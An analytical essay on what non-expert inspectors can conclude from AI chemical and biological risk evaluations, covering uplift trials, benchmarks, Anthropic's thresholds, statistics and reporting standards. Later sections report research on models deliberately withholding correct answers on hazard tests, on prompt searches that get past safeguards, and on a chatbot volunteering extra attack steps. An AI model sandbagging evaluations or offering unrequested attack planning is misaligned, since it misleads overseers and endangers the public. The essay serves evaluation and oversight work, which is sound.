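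"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than it sounds. To count as material, an improvement had to be at least a tenth of the grading scale, remain statistically significant after a correction for the many measures tested, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. This strict rule guards against false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, which should worry an inspector more when trying to show that a model is safe.

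In a smaller trial, Reflection, which develops the Beam model, compared how well novices could write a laboratory plan with Beam and with Kimi K3, a competing model that anyone can download. Like Meta's comparison with other downloadable models, this can show what a release would add, but not how much either model helps compared with the internet. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the result wasn't statistically significant, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company's own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

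### Do developers' biology tests measure weapons risk?

The dispute over what these tests show predates the trials. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the published biology tests of eight AI companies. They concluded that the tests weren't strong evidence that models could help amateurs make a biological weapon. Most public tests were close to saturation, and companies disclosed too little about the private ones for outsiders to interpret the results. Anthropic, for example, had set one threshold at five times an internet-only score of 25%, which implies 125%, and hadn't explained what range the scores could take.

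They also questioned whether some tests resembled the problems an attacker would face. An attacker doesn't need to find the planted errors in ProtocolQA, for example, because the correct procedures are already public. A written test also can't measure manual skill, or whether someone could get a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly urges policymakers to demand precise accounts of how AI would increase the risk of physical harm, and realistic studies with proper controls. The laboratory trial has since strengthened the sceptics' case, because models that outscored virologists on written tests gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work.

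Motive and logistics limit the risk too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that biological attacks are extremely rare, although the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine. Most people with the skills evidently don't want to use them this way. But tests that focus on laboratory work could also understate the danger. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer that the operational side of an attack was less well understood, and current models may already be useful for planning and logistics.

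SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives the best defence of the tests. It accepts that real-world trials are stronger evidence, and compares written tests to the laboratory studies that come before a drug's clinical trials. Written tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, and a model that does badly despite thorough elicitation probably lacks the capability. A trial can also mislead, for instance if it is too short, has too few participants or recruits the wrong kind of people. Officials might then wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, which could do far more harm than a false alarm.

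Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg agreed that a low score is reassuring and a high one ambiguous. They thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out the risk. They also suspected that sceptics overestimated how much manual skill matters. The laboratory trial gives this some support, since 55% of novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected.

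Leading models now rarely get low scores, which is a problem for SecureBio's argument. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that companies could rely on benchmarks to help rule out risks only while models did worse than experts. He proposed running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the written tests that companies run on each model in between. Some models would then be in public use for months before a trial covered them. Righetti considered that tolerable only if the developer could still tighten the safeguards, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model.

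Cost is a weaker objection to such trials than it seems, because benchmarks can also be expensive and often become too easy for models within months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test had cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. He thought a shortage of people able to run trials was the bigger obstacle, since the Active Site trial had taken a team of four more than a year.

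Written tests can stand in for trials only if researchers show that people achieve more in trials when they use models that score higher on the tests. SecureBio calls measures that would meet this condition "correlates of uplift". The obvious way to check is to assign participants to different models and compare what they achieve. The Active Site trial can't show this because participants could switch between models freely. Because so few people finish, comparing four models by completion rates could take well over 1,000 participants.

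SecureBio suggests a cheaper approach that uses the records of participants' conversations with the models. Researchers could find the points where bad advice stopped someone and turn them into test questions for newer models. Because the original tasks were harmless, the questions would be relatively safe to share. Correct answers from a new model would be good evidence that it had overcome those particular obstacles, although a novice might still fail at the next step.

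## Hazards for which no answer key exists

Written tests and laboratory trials both start from a task that somebody already knows how to do. An answer key contains only what its writers knew and chose to include, so a score is direct evidence about the hazards on their list and at best indirect evidence about others. The margin of error doesn't account for unlisted hazards, including any that nobody has described, because it describes only how much the score might change if the writers drew new questions from the same pool.

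### Four ways to miss a hazard

Adding questions would fix some omissions but not others.

| What the test misses | Example from brewing | Would more questions help? |
|---|---|---|
| A known hazard that the writers thought too sensitive to include | The writers know what makes bottles burst but won't print it | Yes, in a private test |
| A known hazard outside the threat model | The test covers the beer, but the danger is carbon dioxide building up in a closed cellar | Yes, once someone adds the topic |
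| A new combination of harmless parts | Hops are safe and live yeast is safe, but together they can burst a sealed bottle | Partly |
| A discovery that no expert has made | A yeast does something no brewer has ever seen | No |

Sensitive hazards, such as the pandemic agents that Li and colleagues left out of WMDP, are the easiest to add back to testing. A private test can cover them, but it is another secret to protect.

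A hazard outside the threat model needs a new topic, because more questions on the old topics won't measure it. In a podcast from the research organisation RAND (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology there, sorts the risks into three groups: AI might help someone acquire a weapon, get past the controls on materials, or design something not found in nature. A test of laboratory skill could have thousands of questions and still not measure whether a model can help someone get past the controls on materials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a separate test for that, which measures whether a model can evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders.

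An inspector could estimate how many known hazards are missing without learning what they are. Two groups of experts would list hazards separately, and a key holder would count how many appear on both lists. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries with $m$ in common, and the groups worked independently, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose two groups of experts list 40 and 50 hazards, and 25 hazards are on both lists. The method estimates that there are 80 hazards in total. The two lists contain 65 different hazards, so about 15 are probably on neither list. Experts who read the same journals will tend to list the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that no expert could have listed.

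The hops example shows why combinations are harder to test. Brewers sometimes add hops to finished beer for the aroma. Hops carry enzymes that turn some of the leftover sugars the yeast couldn't digest into ones it can. If the brewer then seals the beer in bottles with live yeast, it may start fermenting again and burst them. A test might have one question about hops and another about bottling, and a model could answer both correctly without showing whether it would connect the two.

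One hundred harmless ingredients and techniques make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At WMDP's cost of about $55 a question, covering every group of three would cost nearly $9 million, and experts would still have to work out which groups were dangerous. Testing a model on a sample of harmless combinations is more practical. This can show how good the model is at making connections that weren't in its training data, though not which dangerous ones it would find.

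Nobody can write the answer for a discovery that no expert has made, but AI systems can already contribute to original designs. Hindustan Times reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute turned 16 AI-designed genomes into working viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. The designs came from specialised biological models that output genetic sequences instead of text, so an inspector couldn't have tested them with written questions.

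### An answer to a question nobody asked

In April 2026, the New York Times reported on biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. According to SFist, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the Times that one chatbot had added steps to a hypothetical attack unprompted and "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it."

A fixed test could easily have missed this, because a grader with a rubric has no reason to give credit for useful advice on another subject. Relman noticed it because he was having an open conversation and knew enough to recognise how useful the extra material was.

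But something that surprised Relman isn't necessarily new. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. If the information was public, the chatbot may have raised a known hazard that wasn't on Relman's list but that a specialist in another field might have found routine. Or it may have combined public facts in a new way, which the companies' reply doesn't rule out. Kevin Esvelt told the Times that some chatbots had joined scientific knowledge to strategic planning. Separate tests of biology and planning would miss that combination.

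Developers could learn more from such surprises by asking testers to record any useful advice they hadn't requested. A second expert could then search the literature for each item. An inspector would need to know only how many items the testers recorded and how many of them the second expert couldn't find.

### How Anthropic tests for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

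For Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic relied partly on people's judgments and partly on measurements:

| Evidence | Who took part | Who judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help | Anthropic's own experts and outside ones, including a panel from Deloitte | Largely the same experts | The strongest model they had tested, but few ideas they thought new |
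| Biological attack scenarios | Five teams of three | Outside experts | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Novel chemical agents | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Outside experts | Moderate uplift |
| Defending a crop against disease | Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models | Outside experts | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
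| RNA design | The model, compared with 57 people | Dyno Therapeutics | Average above the 75th percentile of the people |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble | The model, compared with a specialised protein model | Dyno's measurements | Better than the protein model |

Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. In 16 hours, the teams produced plans that the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. Even if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

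The main evidence against CB-2 was that Mythos 5 had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. It reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered novel. It also went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because an attacker doesn't need a new discovery if a combination of published knowledge is already dangerous.

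Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but near the border, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. A rating below CB-2 therefore does not mean that a model can't help with novel weapons.

Mowshowitz describes the earlier version of the threshold as covering significant help to threat actors in general, not only the replacement of specialists. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds close to that earlier version.

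Anthropic also made the final decision itself, through an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, after its specialists wrote up the evidence and colleagues commented on it. MCNAIR, reviewing the later Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the crucial exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. It suggested that Anthropic show an assessor all the unpublished evidence and let the assessor publish a conclusion. This would suit a non-expert inspector, because the assessor could confirm or reject the finding without revealing hazardous information.

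In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic reached this conclusion largely because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic had held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so the finding for Opus 5.5 can't be much more certain.

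Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. Frontier Design is also named on the crop exercise. METR (2026) examined only whether the model might speed up AI research, so its work doesn't support the biological finding.

### Letting an experiment supply the answer

A measurement can replace a written answer key, because an experiment has a result whether or not anyone predicted it. For the viral shell test, Dyno selected 1,000 modified versions of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and it knew which ones assembled properly. Each model gave a probability that each version assembled properly. Dyno hadn't published the sequences, and each model could submit only once, so contamination is very unlikely.

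Anthropic reports the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen version that works than to a randomly chosen one that fails:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{works}} > s_{\text{fails}})$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In an invented brewing example, a model estimates the probability that each of five beers will finish fermenting. It gives 90%, 60% and 40% to the three that do, and 50% and 20% to the two that stall. The model correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of a finished beer and a stalled one, so it scores 0.83.

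An inspector who knows no biology can compare that figure with 0.5 and with the score of a simpler method. The laboratory could also publish a hash of its measurements before the model answers, which would prevent the laboratory from changing them afterwards. The inspector would still have to trust that the laboratory measured correctly.

This test has weak reference points. It has no human baseline, and every model Anthropic tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the benchmark, a protein model applied in the simplest way. Beating the benchmark therefore no longer distinguishes a new model from an older one. Anthropic found a more informative difference when it gave the models training data from a related virus. Most of the earlier models then did worse than they had with no data, while Mythos 5's performance held steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment.

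A prediction test also doesn't measure invention, since somebody had to make all 1,000 versions before the model's predictions could be checked. Dyno's RNA test goes further by requiring new designs. The model receives measured scores for some sequences but no explanation of what the scores mean. An inspector can read the result as a rank among the 57 human participants.

One of Mythos 5's eight attempts produced a better design than any of the 57 people did. Even if the model's attempts were no better than a typical participant's, one of them would still rank first among all 65 about 12% of the time ($8/65$). The model's average, which was above the 75th percentile, is stronger evidence than its best design.

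The score may also understate the model's ability. MCNAIR estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources that Mythos 5.1 had on this test, and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing. An inspector could ask for a graph of this. If the score is still rising at the most computing tried, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 improved on most measures in a longer version of the test, where it could study earlier attempts. This matters for novel hazards because discovery usually involves learning from failed attempts.

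Designing RNA sequences when you know which number to maximise is easier than inventing a weapon, which would require deciding what to aim for and satisfying many requirements at once. Similarly, Anthropic gives less weight to measured tasks because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. Guerra points out in *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, that researchers cannot directly check whether success on the proxy task predicts the ability to build a weapon, because that would mean having someone build one.

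Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons because an evaluator can run a new attack on an isolated copy of a computer system and see whether it works, even if no expert thought of it beforehand. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told the Financial Times that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically require slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Anthropic reported no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. An outsider can check that finding more easily than the one about novel biological weapons.

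### Asking experts whether an idea is new

When nobody can run the experiment, a panel of experts can judge whether the model's ideas are original. An inspector will learn most if each member answers separately and names the closest published work. Even an official with no scientific training can confirm that a cited paper exists, though another expert may have to check that it contains the same idea. A single earlier paper can show that an idea isn't new, but experts can miss papers, so a failed search doesn't prove that the idea is original.

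The panel also has to decide whether the idea would work, which is harder. When Mythos 5 went beyond the literature, participants had to rely on their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. Anthropic couldn't test the designs in a laboratory before launch, so the experts may have dismissed some that would have worked or been impressed by some that would have failed. A correct unusual idea may look much like a wrong one, so a panel is likely to be least reliable on the most important discoveries.

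A low count of original ideas may also reflect poor elicitation. The chemistry reviewers found that Mythos 5 had difficulty going beyond the published literature on threats without specialised prompts. A panel with better prompts might have reached a different conclusion. MCNAIR noted that only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons for Mythos 5.1, so one member's skill with prompts could have affected the result considerably.

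Test builders could measure a panel's judgment by mixing the model's ideas with harmless discoveries that other scientists have confirmed but not yet published, and with plausible ideas that failed in the laboratory. If the panel rejects half of the real discoveries, the inspector should assume that it also rejects many of the model's good ideas. This check needs no hazardous material, but the test builders would have to persuade scientists to share results before publication.

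If a panel succeeds, its report may be the first written description of the hazard, so the organisers should decide before the panel starts work who will receive the report.

### General ability as a warning sign

A knowledge-restricted inspector can't recognise a novel hazard directly. If it flagged everything unfamiliar, it would flag even the contents of an introductory virology textbook, because its builders removed that subject from its knowledge. It has to rely on signs it can assess without knowing the subject, such as success at predicting unpublished results, improvement over repeated attempts, or generalists matching specialists on a harmless project. These signs mainly indicate general scientific ability.

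Anthropic already uses general ability in this way for known weapons. One reason it gave for treating Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless compelling evidence showed otherwise was that the model was generally stronger than several earlier ones for which it hadn't ruled out CB-1. An inspector who knows no biology could apply the same rule, since it only requires comparing models. The inspector can't yet apply it to novel weapons, because Anthropic hasn't classified any model as CB-2.

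The inspector could instead flag every model above a chosen level of general ability, but most of the flagged models would probably not be able to help create a novel hazard. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3 of 30 models have this capability. If the inspector flags those 3 and 18 of the other 27, only one in seven flagged models has it. General ability also rises with almost every new generation of models, so every leading model would soon be above the chosen level, and the inspector could not use it to tell which was more dangerous.

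The harm false alarms do depends on what they trigger. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent most biology requests to an older model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company later cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The safeguards judged individual requests rather than whole models, but they show how much legitimate work a broad precaution can interrupt.

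A milder response would make false alarms easier to tolerate. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon. A general-ability alarm could similarly trigger an expert panel or a new round of measured tasks. A false alarm would then take up specialists' time without stopping anyone's research.

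The alarm would also miss some dangerous models. The specialised models behind the bacterial viruses can be relatively small, according to Hindustan Times, and a model that only outputs genetic sequences would fail a general science exam. An inspector would do better to ask the developers of such a model what they built it to design and what kind of data they trained it on. They can answer both without describing a hazard.

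## What a non-expert inspector can certify from the score

An inspector with a score, a human baseline and an account of the method still has to decide what they justify saying about the model. Under the rule Li and colleagues gave for WMDP, a low score is reassuring but a high one is inconclusive.

Caution about high scores is justified because cues in the answer options, leaked questions or general ability can produce them. A high score should still raise the inspector's estimate of the risk, by an amount that depends on how often models without the capability score as high.

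A low score is reassuring only about what the test covered, and only if the model had a fair chance to answer and made a real attempt.

### Low scores from models that know the answers

A model that understands the refractometer problem could do badly on a brewing test for any of four reasons, and the inspector cannot tell from the low score which one applies. The provider's filter may have blocked every question that mentions alcohol. The tester may have allowed only one word per answer, which left no room for working. Correcting the reading takes a formula, and the model may have had no calculator. Or the model may have known the answer and given a different one.

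Blocked questions are the easiest to detect, but only if someone counts them. Jin and colleagues scored an empty or unreadable reply as a wrong answer in their knowledge test, and gave an empty reply nearly full marks for safety in their refusal test. Both choices make a model look less dangerous. They matter a great deal for some commercial services. On one, 78.6% of the turns in the refusal test returned no text. Jin and colleagues treat these empty replies as filtering by the service rather than refusal by the model, and also report results without them. The distinction matters to an inspector because a developer can change a filter overnight, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't get the filter.

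Blocking can also go unnoticed in an overall score. If a filter blocked all 304 hazard-specific questions in that knowledge test and nothing else, the total would fall by at most 8 points, which an inspector could mistake for an ordinary difference between models. An inspector should therefore ask for the number of refusals and empty replies in each question category.

An inspector who wants to know what a model can do should use the higher of two scores, one from the model with its safeguards and one from a version without refusal training. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend testing both ways in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They point out that the version with safeguards sometimes scores higher, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages the model.

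Missing tools are harder to notice because nothing in the transcript looks wrong. Jin and colleagues gave the models no tools in their chemistry and biology tests, but in a small cybersecurity trial the models could run commands, write programs and search the web inside an isolated system. A test without a search engine measures what the model knows unaided, whereas an attacker would have one. The language of the questions may matter too. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a July 2026 brief on testing for these risks in several languages.

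Models can also underperform on purpose.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B multiple-choice questions from WMDP and two other science tests. They kept the questions on which the model gave the same answer in at least 12 of 15 attempts, then asked each one again after a sentence that stated a harmful purpose. In 73 combinations of question and purpose, 52 of them from WMDP, the model switched to a different answer in at least four of five attempts. In 3,983 combinations, it kept its usual answer in at least four of five.

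The switches make up 1.8% of these cases, so at that rate they would lower a test score by less than 2 points. The researchers excluded refusals and cases with mixed results. Some of the 73 switches may be due to chance. If the model's true consistency on every question were only 80%, the minimum the researchers accepted, chance alone would produce about 37. A switch doesn't prove intent either, because the added sentence may have confused the model. The experiment does show that a model's answer to a harmless question can depend on why the user seems to be asking. It doesn't show that published scores are too low, because WMDP questions normally come without any stated purpose.

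An inspector can use the same comparison without knowing any biology or even having the answer key. The evaluator asks each question in several neutral wordings and settings, and the inspector checks how often the answers change. If they change often, the score depends heavily on the wording and setting.

The paper is mainly about catching such behaviour. The researchers trained an "observer", an extra role within the same model that answers questions about what the model did and why. Across five kinds of misbehaviour it had an average AUROC of 0.907, though on the switched answers it did slightly worse than the best alternative. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour is, but the number of false alarms does. On the full set, a detector that caught 90% of switched answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would find about 66 of the 73 and raise 398 false alarms. An inspector could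 treat a large number of flags as a reason to investigate, but not as a count of withheld answers.

Evaluators with access to the weights can look for knowledge that the model doesn't show. Li and colleagues tested their unlearned models with a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to predict the right option from the model's activations. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than guessing. They also used a program that searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. These are good signs, but the prompt search used just one question from each of two fields, and the probe could have missed knowledge stored in a more complicated form. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method,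 which changes only three layers, may hide knowledge more than remove it.

### From a score to a probability

An invented example shows how much these problems matter. Before the test, an inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hazardous capability. The test clears any model that scores below the pass mark. On this test, 90% of models with the capability reach the mark, and so do 30% of models without it.

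Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are capable and 270 of those reach the mark. So do 210 of the other 700. The chance that a model is capable, given that it reached the mark, is

$$\frac{270}{270 + 210} \approx 56\%$$

Of the 520 models that fall short, 30 are capable, or about 6%.

This test fits Li and colleagues' rule. Reaching the mark multiplies the odds of capability by $0.9/0.3 = 3$, while falling short divides them by $0.7/0.1 = 7$, so a low score is more informative. This depends on the test's error rates and isn't true of low scores in general. If 95% of the models without the capability fell short of the mark, reaching it would raise the probability of capability from 30% to 89%.

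If a third of the capable models withhold their answers and always fall short, the test catches 60% of capable models instead of 90%. Of the 300 capable models, 120 then fall short, along with the same 490 others, so a model that falls short has a 20% chance of being capable. Falling short now divides the odds that a model is capable by only 1.75. A high score loses less of its value, since the probability that a high-scoring model is capable drops from 56% to 46%. Withheld answers do the most damage to a low score, which is the result a developer would most like an inspector to certify.

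The starting estimate matters as much as the test does:

| Chance of capability before the test | After reaching the mark | After falling short | After falling short, if a third of capable models withhold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2% | 6% |
| 30% | 56% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% | 92% | 36% | 70% |

For a new model from a leading developer, the bottom row is probably the most realistic, since some developers already treat existing models as capable of helping with known weapons. If such a model scores low, an inspector should suspect a problem with the test before believing the result.

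Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because models that withheld their answers the first time may well do so again. In the 30% case, if they always do, falling short twice leaves a 23% chance of capability, slightly more than falling short once. The chance rises because models without the capability sometimes reach the mark by luck, while the withholding models never do. An inspector who treated the two tests as independent would calculate 12% and be falsely reassured. A check that fails for different reasons, such as a probe or further training on harmless text, would add much more information than a repeat of the test.

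With a single pass mark, evaluators must also pass or fail models whose results are unclear. McCaslin and colleagues prefer separate thresholds for "ruling in" and "ruling out" a capability, which evaluators should set before the test. In their made-up example, novices score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that it has the skill, so the model needs further tests.

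An inspector can also use two cutoffs on one test. Suppose that 3% of models with the hazardous capability score below the lower cutoff and 60% score above the upper one. Among models without it, 50% score below the lower cutoff and 5% above the upper one. If the inspector starts with a 30% chance that a model has the capability, a score below the lower cutoff reduces that chance to 2.5%, and a score above the upper cutoff raises it to 84%. Both results are clearer than those from a single cutoff, but about 43% of models score between the two. Their chance of having the capability is 26%, close to the starting 30%, so the inspector should report having learned almost nothing about them.

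### Checks that don't require reading the questions

Control models are the best source for the 90% and 70% in the example. Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment provides three before-and-after pairs. On the biology questions, Yi-34B scored 75.3% before unlearning and 30.7% after, while its MMLU score fell by only 2 points. Mixtral fell from 74.8% to 34.0%, and the two versions of Zephyr-7B make up the third pair. A pass mark of 50% would classify all six models correctly. If a private test on the same subject couldn't separate these pairs, the inspector would have good reason to reject it.

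A control model that lacks the hazardous knowledge should be normal in other respects. One of the older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by only 4 points but cut its MMLU score by 13. That model would be a poor control because it lost general ability and kept most of its biology knowledge.

Controls can show that a test is bad more easily than they can show that it's good. If a test catches all three capable controls, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of capable models it catches is only 37%. To raise that limit to 90%, the test would have to catch 29 out of 29 capable controls, and the controls would have to resemble the model under test. In practice, the estimated detection rate will depend partly on expert judgement, and the inspector should record whose judgement it was.

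The inspector can also use controls to test the evaluating team, by giving it a capable model under a false name and not revealing what other teams scored with it. If others got 65% and this team gets 45%, its elicitation is weak, and its low score for the new model deserves little weight. If a developer is willing to supply a model that conceals what it knows, the inspector can also test whether the team detects the concealment.

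To help explain a low score, the key holder mixes in questions on ordinary biology that are as hard for other models as the sensitive ones. Suppose a model gets 85% of 40 ordinary questions right but only 45% of 40 sensitive ones. The 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, so luck can't explain it. The developer may have filtered the subject out of the training data, and should be able to document this. If it can't, the inspector should suspect refusals, blocked questions or withheld answers. A score far below what guessing would produce is also suspicious. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guessed blindly would get fewer than 15 right less than 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests either that the model recognises right answers and avoids them or that someone has mixed up the key.

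The inspector should also use two key holders, so that neither can decide the result alone. They should work for different organisations and write their questions separately. With 100 questions each and scores near 50%, the two scores should usually be within 14 percentage points of each other. A larger gap may only mean that one set is harder, which the inspector can check by giving both sets to the control models. If the controls do equally well on both sets and the new model doesn't, one set may have leaked.

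None of this works unless the developer provides the right version of the model. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that, under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing. Free access to the public version wouldn't be enough, so an inspector should also request the version without refusal training.

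Finally, the inspector should record who vouches for each part of the result:

| Claim | Who vouches for it | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplied the right model | The developer | The version's hash, if an enclave or the developer provides one |
| The questions match the threat | Outside experts | Their names, employers and interests, and that they signed before seeing scores |
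| The keys are correct | Two key holders | Whether both sets separate the control models |
| The marking followed the key | The grader | Marks on planted answers, and known bias between model families |
| The model did its best | The evaluators | Their result on the disguised control, the tools allowed, and counts of refusals and empty replies |
| The score supports the finding | The inspector | The thresholds, the arithmetic and the wording |

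The last row is the only one the inspector can vouch for alone. If an outside expert won't certify the questions, the inspector can't make up for that by examining the statistics more carefully.

### Guidance on reporting

The UK's AI Safety Institute has issued guidelines on elicitation, but McCaslin and colleagues found no earlier guidance that covered a whole evaluation in a form developers could easily use in a model report. Their standard has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Most criteria concern whether the developer disclosed something, such as the number of questions or the safeguards active during the test, so a non-expert can apply many of them. Five people used a draft of the standard to score two real reports, to test whether they interpreted it the same way.

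The standard also lets a developer omit details that are too dangerous to publish if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied the standard to recent reports and accepted a missing sensitive detail only if a third party had attested to it. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly divides information into what the Forum's member companies, which develop AI models, should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. A non-expert inspector probably needs to name one of those trusted experts to read the information reserved for them.

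As McCaslin and colleagues state, a full score on their standard doesn't mean that a model is safe. A developer could describe a useless test perfectly, so an inspector who relies on the checklist alone can certify only the reporting.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe AVERI's four-level scale for how much confidence a finding deserves. Auditors at the lowest level depend heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest can rule out significant deception by the company. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the first level takes a few weeks, the second months and the third years, and the fourth requires continuous auditing. Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Even if they were, a developer might replace a model several times before a third-level audit was complete.

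### Three findings

The examples below concern an invented Model A that fell short of the mark on an invented Test T.

| Proposed finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Model A scored 41% on Test T, below the mark of 60% set in advance. This is not a finding about its safety." | The key holder's confirmation of the score; the number of scored attempts; the human baseline; the exact version, settings and tools; counts of refusals and empty replies |
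| "Test T did not detect expert-level troubleshooting ability in Model A. Under the same conditions, it detected this ability in 27 of 30 control models that have it and wrongly reported it in 9 of 30 that do not." | All of the above; results from both kinds of control; scores with and without refusal training; a second key holder; evidence that the evaluators can elicit a strong performance |
| "Model A would not materially help a novice to do the work that Test T represents." | All of the above; a trial with people, or proof that scores on Test T predict the results of such trials; several different checks for withheld answers; assurance that the developer didn't supply a doctored model |

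Any careful inspector can sign the first finding, but it needs the second sentence because a busy minister may read "below the mark" as "safe".

The second statement is probably the strongest that a non-expert can honestly sign today. It gives readers the error rates and lets them supply their own starting estimate, which is better than hiding that estimate inside a single probability. The detection figures need a margin of error too, since 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. Thirty suitable controls of each kind would be hard to find. An inspector who has only three of each should report that number and avoid words such as "reliably".

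The third finding is about people as well as answers, so a written test alone can't support it. It also requires more protection against deception than the first two assurance levels provide. If a developer or minister presses an inspector to sign it, the inspector should offer to sign the second finding instead. "Model A is safe" is a still stronger claim, and would need evidence about every hazard on the experts' list and some that aren't on it.

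If Model A scores high, the inspector can certify that "Model A reached the mark, and we cannot rule out that it has the capability." This statement needs much less evidence than a claim that the model has the capability, and it can still justify precautions. To make the stronger claim, the inspector would need an expert to confirm that the answers were right for the right reasons, and evidence that the model hadn't seen the test.

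Experts may disagree about any of these findings, and a non-expert isn't the right person to settle the argument. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreements, what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and how long the staff had to interpret the results before release. An inspector should publish the same information. For example, readers should know if two of five specialists thought Test T was too easy to fail by accident and the other three disagreed, or if the staff had two days to interpret the results.

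Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to a developer's internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Developers have an interest in this view, but it is hard to dispute here because a developer will usually notice a change in its model before an inspector does.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state a finding's assumptions and the conditions under which it stays valid, and they want the finding to lapse automatically if any of these fails. For Model A, the conditions would include the version, the tools and the secrecy of the questions. New training, a web search tool, a leaked key or a better prompt would each end the second finding. If another team later got 65% from the same version of Model A, the inspector would have to withdraw the second finding, but the first would still be true as a record of what happened on the day.
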